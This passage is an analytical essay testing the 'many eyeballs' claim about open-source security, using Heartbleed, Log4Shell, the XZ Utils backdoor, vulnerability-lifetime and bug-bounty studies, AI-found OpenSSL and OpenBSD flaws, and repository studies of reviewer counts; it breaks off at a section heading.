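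The initiative committed to paying for two full-time OpenSSL developers. It spent $550,000 on the project, about 275 times what OpenSSL had previously received in annual donations, and a further $95,000 on auditing the code. The money paid people to work on OpenSSL rather than adding to the number who might look at it. Ben Laurie, another core developer, claimed that a security audit would have caught Heartbleed. Some developers instead made their own version of the library, LibreSSL, and removed more than 90,000 lines in the first week, which left less code to review.

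Coding Horror recommends paying people to review code too, because understanding someone else's code takes more work than writing one's own, so programmers produce code faster than others can review it. One option is a bug bounty, a reward for whoever reports a flaw. Mehta received $15,000 for reporting Heartbleed and donated the money. But bounties can tempt finders to keep a flaw secret until they can collect a larger payment, and they attract worthless reports that developers have to read.

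### "There weren't any eyeballs"

Raymond defended his law in an interview with the *New York Times* that April, saying that in Heartbleed's case "there weren't any eyeballs". Zemlin gave a similar answer the following February, when he asked an audience why damaging flaws were turning up in open-source code if Linus's law was true. "In these cases the eyeballs weren't really looking," he said (Kerner, 2015, *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security*).

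Raymond's reply was literally wrong, because Henson had reviewed the change. But if Raymond meant that too few people were checking the code, OpenSSL's staffing supports him. His reply was more than an after-the-fact excuse, because anyone could have counted OpenSSL's full-time developers in 2013, before Heartbleed was known, and concluded that the library was getting very little attention for its importance.

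The reply becomes circular if the survival of a bug is the only evidence that nobody looked. Every bug found would then support the law, and every bug missed would only show that too few people had looked properly, so no result could count against it. Raymond's formal version is already difficult to refute because it requires a "large enough" group without giving a number, and it covers "almost every problem", so a single exception doesn't disprove it. Testing the law requires measuring how much scrutiny code received without reference to its bugs, then checking whether code with more scrutiny had fewer bugs.

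Both replies also make the law less useful. In 2013, a website operator could see that OpenSSL was public, old and extremely popular, but would have had to find out separately whether anyone was examining it. Coding Horror quotes a stronger complaint from the security specialist John Viega, who thought many eyeballs were unlikely to make a program more secure but likely to make people *believe* it was. If he was right, popularity could even reduce scrutiny.

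OpenSSL's many users did little to expose Heartbleed, because an ordinary browser sends the correct length and the server then replies correctly. Wheeler concluded that the most efficient way to prevent Heartbleed would have been to test OpenSSL systematically with invalid messages, which is a job for a few people trying to break the software.

*Open Source Quality Challenge Redux* (2014), a post on a Columbia University site, responds to a claim that the open-source movement had kept basic errors out of encryption software. It calls for people to examine code both by eye and with automated tools, including some that analyse the code itself and others that monitor it as it runs. Wheeler cautioned that OpenSSL's needless complexity made it harder for both people and machines to review.

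OpenSSL published a short fix for Heartbleed within six days of Mehta's report. This is consistent with one part of the law, Raymond's claim that the fix will be "obvious to someone", and also with Torvalds's objection that finding the bug is the harder part.

### How a log entry could run code

Programs keep logs so that their operators can see what happened if something goes wrong. The online shop from the earlier example might log every failed login, along with the user name that the customer typed. Log4j, a logging library for Java programs, can also perform lookups, in which it replaces a specially marked expression in a message with the corresponding value, such as the version of Java in use.

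In July 2013, a member of the open-source community asked for a new kind of lookup, one that would use the Java Naming and Directory Interface (JNDI). Java programs use JNDI to find data and other resources by name, including resources on other computers. With the new lookup, an expression in a log message could make Log4j contact another machine. An attack on the shop could then work like this:

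1. The attacker types an expression into the user name field that points to a server under the attacker's control.
2. The login fails, and the shop logs the name.
3. Log4j finds the expression in the message and contacts the attacker's server.
4. The reply leads the shop's computer to load program code and run it.

The attacker needs no account, and nobody at the shop has to click on anything. Any text that a program logs might work the same way. Analysts at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology rated the flaw's severity 10 out of 10.

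The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) gives the most thorough public account of Log4Shell. The Board was a US panel of government officials and industry experts, and this was its first investigation. It traced the flaw to a feature request from 17 July 2013 that included the code to implement it. The Log4j team, a group of volunteers under the non-profit Apache Software Foundation, reviewed the code and accepted it the next day. The feature reached general release in 2014.

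Developers downloaded Log4j 28.6 million times between August and November 2021, and by mid-December almost 7,000 other open-source projects depended on it. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud emailed Apache a description of the flaw and a working demonstration.

### A coding slip and a dangerous feature

Heartbleed happened because the code left out a check that the standard required. A reviewer could have found the mistake by comparing the code with the standard, or by routinely asking whether a length supplied from outside was correct. Neither approach required knowing how attackers might use the leaked memory.

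The JNDI lookup feature behind Log4Shell worked as its requester intended. A reviewer checking whether the new code could fetch information through JNDI would have found that it could, and a test would have confirmed it. To see the danger, a reviewer had to connect three facts: log messages often contain text from strangers, Log4j carried out lookups inside those messages, and a JNDI lookup could bring back code to run.

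The contrast isn't absolute. The Cyber Safety Review Board described Log4Shell as unintended functionality, and it can also be called a missing check, since Log4j failed to restrict which servers a lookup could contact. But the standard specified the check missing in Heartbleed, while a reviewer of Log4j first had to recognize that the feature needed one.

The Board concluded that a focused review by somebody who understood the security implications of JNDI could have identified the flaw in 2013, but that the volunteers had no resources for one. Apache's developers told the Board that automated security testing would not have caught it, although an extensive audit might have. Both groups already knew where the flaw was when they made these judgements. Still, the Board identified the kind of reviewer the project lacked, which is more specific than calling for more reviewers.

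This looks like a shared blind spot, so one outsider who had studied attacks on JNDI might have helped more than several extra volunteers.

Few such outsiders were available in 2013, but in August 2016 two researchers at the Black Hat security conference demonstrated how attackers could use JNDI lookups to run their own code. Others published related work in 2017 and 2019. After the Black Hat talk, security specialists had a description of the danger and access to Log4j's public code, but more than five years passed before somebody reported the problem to Apache.

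This delay suggests that expertise alone would not have solved the problem. Experts had to choose to examine this library over thousands of others, and some may have noticed the danger and kept it to themselves.

### The flaws that followed

Apache released Log4j 2.15.0, with the first official fix, on 10 December 2021. Researchers all over the world were by then studying the library, and the Cyber Safety Review Board lists what they found over the next eighteen days in the version current at the time.

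| Date in December 2021 | What the flaw allowed | Version with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | An attacker could run code by getting text into a log (Log4Shell) | 2.15.0 |
| 14 | An attacker could still run code remotely | 2.16.0 |
| 18 | An attacker could put a program out of service | 2.17.0 |
| 28 | An attacker able to change the logging settings could run code | 2.17.1 |

They also reported a way to run code through the much older version 1.2. Not all of these flaws were mistakes in the repair, and the last was harder to exploit because the attacker first needed control over the settings. But an organization that installed 2.15.0 immediately had to update again within days, and then once more. One US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from Log4j's flaws.

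This is probably the best evidence for Linus's law in either case. After years of little expert attention, Log4j suddenly received a great deal, and people found several serious flaws in less than three weeks. But unlike earlier readers, the newcomers knew that lookups were dangerous and where in the library to start. Each of them may have had a much higher detection probability than a reader in 2013, so we can't attribute the discoveries to the number of people alone.

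Attackers could also watch the fix being developed. Apache's developers discussed it in two public pull requests from 29 and 30 November and published a trial version on 6 December. Three days later, BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, posted about the vulnerability on WeChat. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that BoundaryX, or someone connected with it, had worked out the flaw from the trial version, but could not confirm this. Within days, Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit Log4Shell. The damage seems to have been smaller than many experts predicted, although the Board warned that no authoritative records of it exist.

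The public pull requests complicate the many-eyes assumption. They let outsiders comment on the repair, but they also showed attackers where to look before most users had a fix to install. The first person to understand a flaw in public code may be an attacker, and a defender who understands it at the same moment still has to write, test and distribute a fix.

### The two cases against the four conditions

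Of the four conditions that many eyes need to make code safer, Heartbleed and Log4Shell failed different ones.

| Condition | Heartbleed | Log4Shell |
|---|---|---|
| People look at the code | One core developer reviewed it, on a badly understaffed project | The project team reviewed it, without the resources for a specialist review |
| Someone can recognize the flaw | Likely for a reader who checks lengths that come from outside | Unlikely without knowledge of attacks that use JNDI |
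| Reviewers don't share a blind spot | Unknown, with only one known reviewer | Doubtful, since the team lacked that knowledge |
| The finder reports it | Google and Codenomicon did, but others may have found it earlier | Alibaba's engineer did |

A second careful reviewer might well have caught Heartbleed, because recognizing the mistake took no special knowledge of attacks. But a reviewer who was mainly checking whether heartbeats worked could easily have missed it too.

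The second reviewer's knowledge would have mattered more for Log4Shell than for Heartbleed. CIO's *Why open source software isn't as secure as you think* (2014), though written about Heartbleed, includes this requirement in its account of Linus's law, saying that open-source security depends on large numbers of "sufficiently knowledgeable programmers".

The reporting condition is the hardest to check, because people who find a flaw and keep quiet seldom leave evidence. Some researchers who studied old server logs thought attackers might have used Heartbleed at least five months before its disclosure. The security firm Errata Security replied that a harmless scanning program left the same traces. Bloomberg News, citing two unnamed sources, reported that the US National Security Agency had known about Heartbleed almost from the start and kept it secret to use it. The agency denied this, and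 no public evidence has settled the question.

The earliest Log4Shell activity that the Cyber Safety Review Board could identify began on 1 December 2021, a week after the report to Apache, and looked like somebody testing the Alibaba engineer's demonstration. The Board could not confirm press accounts that the Chinese government had punished Alibaba over its handling of the discovery, but it feared that such stories would discourage other researchers from telling developers what they find.

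### Why two failures are weak evidence about review

Heartbleed and Log4Shell are famous because review did not stop them. Suppose programmers introduce 1,000 vulnerabilities and reviewers catch 950. Someone who studies only the 50 they missed will find that review failed every time, and would find the same if reviewers had caught 50 and missed 950. The missing length checks that reviewers noticed in 2011 have no names or government reports, so the two cases can't show how often review works.

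We also can't tell from Heartbleed and Log4Shell what another reviewer would have added. Particular reviews missed particular flaws, but nobody repeated those reviews with two or three people, or with a specialist. Even the Cyber Safety Review Board's careful conclusion about a focused review is an estimate of what could have happened.

There is no record in either case of several approvers relying on one another. One reviewer is named in the logs for the heartbeat code. ZDNet's *Heartbleed's engineer* mentions "peer programmers" but then describes a single peer reviewer who missed the problem. For Log4j, the Board wrote that the team reviewed the change, but not how many people read it or what each expected of the others. Social loafing could have contributed there, but so could a lack of time or knowledge, and the record is equally consistent with all three.

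Reliance on other people's review may have mattered more among users. Thousands of organizations installed OpenSSL and Log4j without auditing them, and many probably assumed that others had done so, though nobody asked them at the time. This differs from two colleagues relying on each other when they approve the same pull request. Both flaws were also honest mistakes, unlike the backdoor that a contributor hid in the compression tool XZ Utils, so they provide little evidence of how well review catches deliberate deception.

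Heartbleed and Log4Shell each refute the strongest form of the many-eyes assumption, that code must be safe if it is public, reviewed and popular enough. They don't show how long a typical flaw survives, because they are famous partly because they went unnoticed for years. Estimating that requires records of many flaws that never made the news.

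## How long flaws survive in released open-source code

If Linus's law is right, flaws in popular open-source projects shouldn't last long after release. Researchers have tested this with the projects' public histories, which record each change and its date. In eleven well-known projects, the vulnerabilities that developers fixed had been in the code for about four years on average.

### From the faulty change to the fix

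A flaw's lifetime runs from the change that introduced it to the change that fixed it. Suppose the online shop merged its photo upload in March 2020 and added a missing check on file names in March 2024. The flaw's lifetime is four years, even if some others running the same software installed the fix much later.

The date a flaw was fixed is usually easier to find than the date it was introduced, because developers often name the vulnerability when they describe the fix. To find when the flaw was introduced, researchers look up when somebody last changed the faulty lines. But if a developer tidied one of those lines after the flaw was introduced, researchers will get the date of the tidying instead.

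In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated when each flaw was introduced from the lines its fix removed and the lines next to those it added. They averaged the dates when those lines were last changed before the fix. If three lines dated from March 2020 and one from March 2022, the estimate would be September 2020. On 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins other people had already traced, the method overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days. An older method, which takes the most recent date, underestimated it by 347 days. Errors for individual flaws were much larger, with a standard deviation of more than 900 days, so the researchers relied only on averages of at least 20 flaws.

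*The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* found that introducing a vulnerability takes at least four contributing changes on average. A reviewer who reads one of those changes may see only part of the flaw.

### The flaws that nobody has found

Lifetimes are known only for flaws that somebody has found, so the measured lifetimes understate how long flaws usually survive. Suppose a release contains 100 flaws. After ten years, people have found 40 of them, half within the first three years. The median lifetime of the known flaws is three years, but the median for all 100 is more than ten years because 60 are still unfound.

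Statisticians can partly correct for flaws that are known but not yet fixed. Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, studied 6,464 vulnerabilities in six long-term versions of the Linux kernel. If a version still lacked a fix when the study ended, they counted the flaw as having lasted at least that long. They estimated the share of flaws that survive to time t as

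S(t) = ∏ (1 − d/n),

where each date with a fix up to time t contributes one factor, d is the number of flaws fixed on that date, and n is the number still open just before it. If developers fix 2 of 10 open flaws and later 4 of the remaining 8, the share is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. This doesn't help with flaws that nobody has reported, since they aren't in the data at all.

Counts of known flaws can mislead too, because they can rise without the code getting worse. In February 2024, the kernel project took over registering its own vulnerabilities and began to register roughly ten times as many as other organizations had before.

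### OpenBSD from 1998 to 2005

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) traced by hand the origins of 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. Of these, 87 were already present in version 2.3, the earliest version in the study. Half of the 87 were found at least 961 days (2.6 years) after that version's release. The true median lifetime was probably longer, because some of the 87 may have been older than version 2.3 and other flaws remained undiscovered.

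The original flaws seemed to be running out. Reports fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. A statistical model estimated that people had found about 68% of the flaws, which would leave around 40. It also estimated that the expected gap between reports had grown from 20 days to 42.

Ozment and Schechter's finding that flaws in OpenBSD became scarcer contradicted Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), which could not rule out that people go on finding flaws in a piece of software at a constant rate for long periods. Ozment and Schechter had better data on when each flaw appeared. But they chose OpenBSD partly because it was a favourable case with careful developers, and less careful projects may not see the same decline. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD data to 2020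 and added the Firefox browser. Both became less vulnerable with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

Reports may also fall because fewer people are looking. Ozment and Schechter pointed out that vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, for how long or with what skill. Without that information, we can't tell from a falling rate whether more reviewers find more flaws.

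In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) counted the people who contributed fixes to Mozilla, the project behind Firefox, and to the web server Tomcat. In both projects, the number of contributors changed in proportion to the number of fixes. Extra contributors may have allowed more flaws to be fixed, or the projects may have needed them because there were more flaws to fix.

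### Lifetimes in eleven projects

Alexopoulos and colleagues collected 5,914 vulnerabilities from eleven projects written mainly in C and C++. The mean lifetime was 1,501 days, just over four years, and the median was 1,078 days, or about three. Linux, Firefox and Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, supplied more than three-quarters of the sample. Average lifetimes differed a lot between projects, as these six show.

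| Project | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium (browser) | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| FFmpeg (video software) | 3.0 years | 2.3 years |
| Firefox (browser) | 3.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 7.1 years | 6.9 years |
| Tcpdump (network analysis) | 8.7 years | 8.9 years |

GitHub studied 45,000 active code directories and found a similar figure, with vulnerabilities often going undetected for more than four years, according to Help Net Security's *Open source vulnerabilities go undetected for over four years*.

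Heartbleed became notorious for lasting more than two years, but the average OpenSSL vulnerability lasted about three times as long. In Linux, the project that inspired Raymond's law, the average was close to five years. These averages are more likely to be too low than too high, and they make Raymond's word "quickly" hard to defend.

A project with young code can't contain old flaws, and Alexopoulos and colleagues found that flaw lifetimes closely followed the age of the code. The table therefore doesn't rank the projects by how well people examined them.

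They also found that the lifetimes, apart from the very longest, fit an exponential distribution. This would happen if each flaw had the same chance of being discovered every year, however long it had already lasted. A mean lifetime of 1,501 days implies a chance of about 22% a year. Within a single project, broad types of flaw, such as memory errors and poor input checks, showed no clear differences in lifetime. The researchers concluded that people discover a project's flaws in roughly random order.

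If so, the long-lived flaws were not especially deep, and people took a long time to reach them. But the data would not include flaws in a blind spot that everybody shares, so the pattern can't show that such blind spots are rare.

The average age of fixed flaws is also rising, by about 43 days with each calendar year. The researchers thought it more likely that projects still introduce flaws at least about as fast as they fix them than that developers now introduce few and are working through the old ones. In the second case, young flaws should make up a shrinking share of those fixed, but the distribution of ages kept its shape while its mean rose. The researchers found it hopeful that vulnerable code was younger than code in general, and that the gap was growing in Chromium, because this may mean that the oldest code is becoming nearly free of flaws.

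Automated testing has not clearly shortened the lifetimes of flaws either. Fuzzing tools, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and watch for failures, became common in open-source projects around 2016. In Linux, the lifetimes of memory errors, which fuzzers are good at finding, followed the same trend as those of other flaws, although fuzzing might be expected to uncover a wave of old flaws and then catch new ones early. A researcher who fuzzed the kernel's USB code reported batches of vulnerabilities in 2017 and 2019, and some of the flaws that fuzzers found there were about 13 years old. Fuzzing also led to fixes for more than 3,000 Linux bugs, but most never entered the vulnerability records, so the lifetime data may understate what it achieved.

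### More searchers, more discoveries

The best evidence for Linus's law comes from bug bounties. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) analysed 35 public programs on HackerOne, which runs bounties for many organizations. The number of flaws found was proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so a program with twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many flaws.

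Individual researchers soon ran out of discoveries. On the fitted curve, a researcher's tenth flaw in a program was only about 1.4% as likely as their first. Rewards rose for later finds, but not fast enough to make up for the lower odds, so researchers had an incentive to move to another program. Maillart and colleagues explain both results by differences between people. Each newcomer's skills and habits expose some flaws, and once those are gone, the same person finds little more. Raymond wanted many different testers for nearly the same reason.

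The result is an imperfect test of the law. The data come from rewards, so people who searched and found nothing probably don't appear in them. If every researcher counted has found at least one flaw, discoveries will necessarily rise with the number of researchers. Large or careless organizations may also attract more researchers because they have more flaws to find. The bounty hunters also mostly tested companies' systems for money, which is different from volunteers reading public code.

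The programs also competed for reviewers' attention. Each additional program launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one. Discoveries were most frequent soon after a launch, and by week 100 the rate had fallen to about 40% of the rate in week 10. Even when organizations pay for review, then, reviewers tend to move on to newer code.

The history of curl, an open-source project, gives some support to the many-eyes assumption. *Bug finding is slow in spite of many eyeballs* reports that half of curl's 30 vulnerability reports up to early 2015 had arrived in the previous two years, and that reports doubled between 2013 and 2014 while the code grew fairly steadily. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, took this as a sign that more people were looking, or that users had become better at recognizing security problems.

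### The delay that exposed XZ Utils

Two releases of XZ Utils, a set of compression tools, contained a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to get into a system. The releases came out in late February and on 9 March 2024, according to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024). OSnews noted that a regular contributor had added the backdoor. It threatened SSH, which administrators use to log in to computers remotely.

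The engineer Andres Freund noticed that SSH logins on a development version of the Debian operating system were slower than usual and used a lot of processing power. He also saw errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. He investigated and, on 29 March, published *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), about a month after the first affected release.

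This is almost exactly the process Raymond described. Somebody running unfinished software noticed a strange symptom and traced it to its source, which he could do because the code was open. A month is also very short compared with how long ordinary vulnerabilities last.

Whether Freund's discovery was luck depends on how many other people might have made it. If 1,000 users of the development version each had a 0.1% chance of tracing the delay, the chance that at least one would succeed was 63%. Freund himself was then unlikely to find the backdoor, but it was fairly likely that someone would. If only 20 people had the skill and patience, each with the same 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed was 2%. We can't tell from one success which case is closer to the truth, and any backdoor that nobody noticed would be missing from the record.

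But the attacker didn't intend to slow down logins, and a version that didn't do so would have given Freund no delay to investigate. The XZ Utils case therefore supports Raymond's account of how people find bugs, but it is poor evidence that they can reliably find deliberate sabotage.

### What AI systems have found in old code

Since 2025, AI systems have found vulnerabilities in projects that people had examined for decades. The security company AISLE builds a system that analyses code without step-by-step human direction. Fort reports in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that the system found three of the four vulnerabilities in OpenSSL's September 2025 security release, all twelve in January 2026 and five of the seven in April 2026. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes AISLE's count that it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws given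 2025 identifiers in the public register of vulnerabilities.

AISLE has an interest in reporting impressive numbers, but OpenSSL accepted and fixed these flaws, so they were real. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits one of the January flaws to two AISLE researchers and one person from another company, Metadust.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* reports that some of the January flaws dated from 1998. That makes them about four times as old as the average flaw in Alexopoulos and colleagues' OpenSSL sample. eSecurity Planet's *OpenSSL Vulnerabilities Cause Risk of Remote Code Execution* reports that most had low severity ratings.

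In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD that could crash a machine. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. The flaw must have entered the code around 1999, so it was probably there for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, but their 140 vulnerabilities could not include it because nobody had reported it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, where vulnerabilities lasted three years on average in the 2022 study.

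Anthropic claimed to have found thousands more flaws in major operating systems, browsers and other software. Most were still being disclosed privately to developers when it made the announcement, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*. Outsiders could not yet check that total, so it is much weaker evidence than the OpenSSL flaws.

### The cost of checking reports

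A list of confirmed vulnerabilities leaves out the reports that developers read and rejected. If a project receives 100 machine-written reports and each takes three hours to check, its developers spend six hours per real flaw when 50 reports are correct, and 60 hours when only five are. A project with the lower success rate could still list just as many discoveries if it received ten times as many reports.

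Language models make this problem worse because they can write a detailed and convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist. The report may take seconds to write, but a maintainer has to understand the code well enough to show that the report is wrong. A small volunteer team could lose more reviewing time to false reports than it gains from real ones. OpenSSL's confirmed flaws don't show how common false reports are, because the company that reported those flaws had good reason to check its findings first.

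Correct reports also take work to handle. When reports to curl increased in 2013 and 2014, before today's AI systems, the average time from report to publication was 25 days, compared with 19 over the project's whole history. AISLE has reduced this work somewhat by supplying fixes, which OpenSSL accepted for half of AISLE's findings, but someone at OpenSSL still had to check that each fix was right.

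### What the old flaws imply about human readers

AISLE says some of the January flaws evaded "thousands of security researchers". That assumes thousands of researchers read the relevant lines, which nobody has shown. OpenSSL's fame since Heartbleed doesn't show which parts of it people examined.

When a flaw survives for 27 years, the code may have had no careful readers, or many readers who all missed the flaw for the same reason. Someone may also have found it and kept quiet. The flaw's age alone doesn't show which of these happened. Most of the OpenSSL flaws were of low severity, so people may also have looked mainly for serious problems and done reasonably well at removing them.

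Finding at least some of the flaws did not require unusual insight. The January flaw that AISLE shares with Metadust was a missing check on values in an incoming file, the same general kind of mistake as Heartbleed. It affected only recent versions of OpenSSL, so developers had introduced it years after Heartbleed made such mistakes famous. People knew how to recognize this kind of mistake, but apparently nobody checked those lines for it before release. A machine that checks every line equally thoroughly has a clear advantage in finding such flaws.

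These old flaws also make the hopeful sign in Chromium less convincing as a guide to other projects. Old code may look nearly free of flaws because people have removed them or because they have stopped looking. Alexopoulos and colleagues doubted that people looking for flaws treated old and even older code very differently, but the flaws from the late 1990s show that at least some very old code was still flawed.

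Comparing independent searches could help estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose one system finds 20 flaws and another finds 10, with 5 in common. The first system found half of the flaws that the second found, so it may have found half of all the flaws, which would put the total at about 40. Such an overlap occurred when AISLE and Anthropic independently found one of the OpenSSL flaws fixed in April 2026. But the calculation assumes that the searches are independent. If both systems tend to find and miss the same flaws, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

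The same problem weakens any claim that AI systems now supply the "enough eyeballs" that Raymond wanted. A thousand runs of one model may share a blind spot, so they are not equivalent to a thousand testers with different tools and habits. Using different models, or having people work alongside them, could restore some of that variety. However, one company's system found nearly all the OpenSSL vulnerabilities registered for 2025, while the library's huge number of users found very few.

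Automated search supports Raymond's idea that more searching will find more flaws, but it largely departs from his assumption that a large community would do the searching without being directed. In OpenSSL and OpenBSD, some flaws went unfound for more than 25 years until somebody deliberately used a machine to search the code.

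## Repository studies of reviewer numbers and review thoroughness

A project's repository records who made each change, and its review system records who commented on or approved it. Researchers can match these records with later bug reports and compare thousands of files that received different amounts of attention. Some of the results seem to contradict Linus's law, because files that more people had changed or reviewed were more likely to contain a vulnerability. But the code that gets the most reviewers is often the code that was most likely to go wrong anyway.

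### Files that many developers changed

In 2010, Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams tested Linus's law on three open-source projects: the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, the programming language PHP, and the network traffic analyser Wireshark. In all three, a file that six or more developers had changed was at least four times as likely to contain a vulnerability as a file that fewer developers had changed, according to *Publications*, the Rochester Institute of Technology's list of Meneely's papers.

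Meneely and Williams, in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, counted the developers who changed each file in the 16 months before a release of the kernel, or in the 24 months before a release of PHP or Wireshark. They then traced vulnerabilities reported after the release to the files that needed fixing. In every project, the vulnerable files had more developers and more changes on average than other files.

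| Project | Developers in the project | Developers per file: no known vulnerability / vulnerable | Changes per file: no known vulnerability / vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 557 | 2.2 / 5.0 | 4.0 / 14.2 |
| PHP | 84 | 1 / 6 | 2 / 18 |
| Wireshark | 19 | 3 / 6 | 4 / 13 |

If Linus's law applied here, the safer files should have had more developers, but they had fewer. Meneely suggested that this reflected "too many cooks in the kitchen". Developers who don't coordinate may leave something out of a shared file or add it twice.

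Meneely and Williams counted the people who changed a file, not the people who reviewed it. Their count leaves out a developer who read the whole file carefully and changed nothing, but includes one who added a vulnerability. Each extra person in the data may therefore have introduced flaws as well as found them. The result is some evidence about how security relates to the number of people changing the code, but very little about how it relates to the number reviewing it.

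The number of changes could also explain much of the difference. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of introducing a vulnerability, whoever makes it. A file with 4 changes then has about a 4% chance of containing one, and a file with 14 changes has about a 13% chance. Those change counts are roughly the averages for the kernel, so the second file would be about three times as likely to contain a vulnerability even if the number of developers had no effect.

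It's also hard to see six as a general limit on how many people should work on a file, because six people were almost a third of Wireshark's developers but only about 1% of the kernel's.

Meneely also looked at connections between developers, counting two people as connected if they had changed the same file within a month of each other. Files were more likely to be vulnerable if they linked otherwise separate groups of developers, or if their developers were working on many other files at the time. Both results fit the idea that poor coordination causes flaws, but people from different groups would naturally work on a file at the centre of a program, and such a file might be risky for other reasons.

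Meneely, Williams and a colleague found a different pattern for team size when they followed a Cisco networking product for five years. A larger team and steady growth were associated with better quality in later months, while accelerating growth was associated with worse quality. If the "too many cooks" problem is real, it may have more to do with how quickly newcomers arrive than with team size.

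### Prediction and advice

Meneely combined the number of developers with three related measures to predict which kernel files were vulnerable. The model flagged 5.3% of the files, which included 31.6% of the vulnerable ones. A security team with little time could sensibly start with those files, whether or not the number of developers causes vulnerabilities.

Advice on how to organize a project needs stronger evidence. In the slides *Detecting the 1%*, Williams recommends not letting too many people change the same critical file. This would help if having many people change a file causes vulnerabilities. But if the file is vulnerable because it is complicated and constantly needs changes, limiting it to five people would leave the same work to be done and fewer people who understand the code well enough to review it.

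The number of developers may also add little to predictions based on other measures. Meneely and Williams, in *Evaluating a Suite of Developer Activity Metrics as Measures of Security Vulnerabilities*, cite work by Weyuker and colleagues, who tried to find the 20% of files with the most faults. The files they chose contained 83.9% of the faults when they left out information about developers and 84.9% when they included it.

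Favato, Ishitani and colleagues (2019), in *Linus's Law*, measured attention even more indirectly, by counting how many times people had forked, or copied, various Python projects. They used automated tools to look for programming flaws in the projects and found no correlation between forks and flaws. But people can fork a project without reading its code, so this is weak evidence against the law.

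### Counting reviewers in Chromium

A later study came closer to testing the many-eyes assumption by counting reviewers. Meneely and seven colleagues (2014) analysed 159,254 code reviews in the Chromium browser project and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers accounted for file size.

However, files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews of vulnerability fixes. According to the summary from RIT, unfamiliarity between collaborators was also a risk factor. The finding about experience fits the Log4Shell case, where one reviewer who understood attacks on JNDI might have helped more than several who didn't.

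The Chromium result is easy to misread because a file can have many reviewers even if each change to it had only one. Suppose ten colleagues take turns reviewing 50 changes to a file, with one reviewer per change. If each change has a 1% chance of leaving a vulnerability behind, the file has about a 40% chance of containing at least one. Another file has had a single change, which three people reviewed together. The second file has fewer reviewers in total, though its one change received more scrutiny, and its risk is much lower.

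A frequently changed file accumulates both reviewers and flaws over the years, so the study can't show whether a team's next pull request should have one reviewer or two.

### Why risky code gets more reviewers

Even a study that counted reviewers for each change would be confounded, because people usually ask for more reviewers when a change looks dangerous. The danger affects both the number of reviewers and the number of flaws.

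Suppose a project merges 1,000 changes. Of these, 900 are simple and get one reviewer each, and 1% of them still contain a flaw after review. The other 100 are risky and get three reviewers each, and 5% still contain a flaw. With only one reviewer each, 10% of the risky changes would still contain a flaw.

| | 900 simple changes | 100 risky changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed after the actual reviews | 9 with one reviewer each | 5 with three reviewers each | 14 |
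| Flawed if every change had one reviewer | 9 | 10 | 19 |

Extra reviewers halved the number of flawed risky changes, from 10 to 5. Someone looking only at the project's records might still conclude that extra reviewers make code worse, because changes with three reviewers are five times as likely to be flawed as changes with one. The records can't show the benefit because no risky change had only one reviewer, so the bottom row of the table is hypothetical.

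Real changes probably do differ this much in risk. In 2013, Meneely and colleagues traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server to 124 changes that contributed to them. On average, these changes added or removed more than twice as much code as other changes. A change was also twice as likely to contribute to a vulnerability when its author was new to that part of the code. A sensible team would have more people review a large change from a newcomer, but that change might still be riskier than a small one from an expert.

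Researchers try to deal with confounding by comparing similar code. The Chromium researchers accounted for file size, checking whether more reviewers still went with more vulnerabilities among files of similar size. This removes the risk that comes from size, but ten lines that check passwords can be more dangerous than 1,000 lines of translated menu text. If all 1,000 changes in the example were 50 lines long, adjusting for size would not change the misleading fivefold difference.

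Confounding can also make review look more effective than it is. Before a deadline, developers may skip discussing a change and test it less. The change then has little review and many bugs, but some of those bugs come from the hurry. Comparisons between human-written code and agent-authored pull requests can be confounded too, since developers may give agents different kinds of tasks.

The finding about experienced reviewers in Chromium is harder to dismiss. If a project sends its security specialists to the most dangerous files, those files should appear less safe than average, but they appeared safer. Still, people who have worked on vulnerability fixes may often review files where somebody has already removed the obvious vulnerabilities. The result supports choosing reviewers for their experience, but it doesn't show how many flaws they would prevent.

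A project could get a much clearer answer by choosing at random which changes receive a second reviewer. Risky and simple changes would then be about equally common among those with and without a second reviewer, even if nobody knows how to measure some of the risks.

### Did the reviewers take part?

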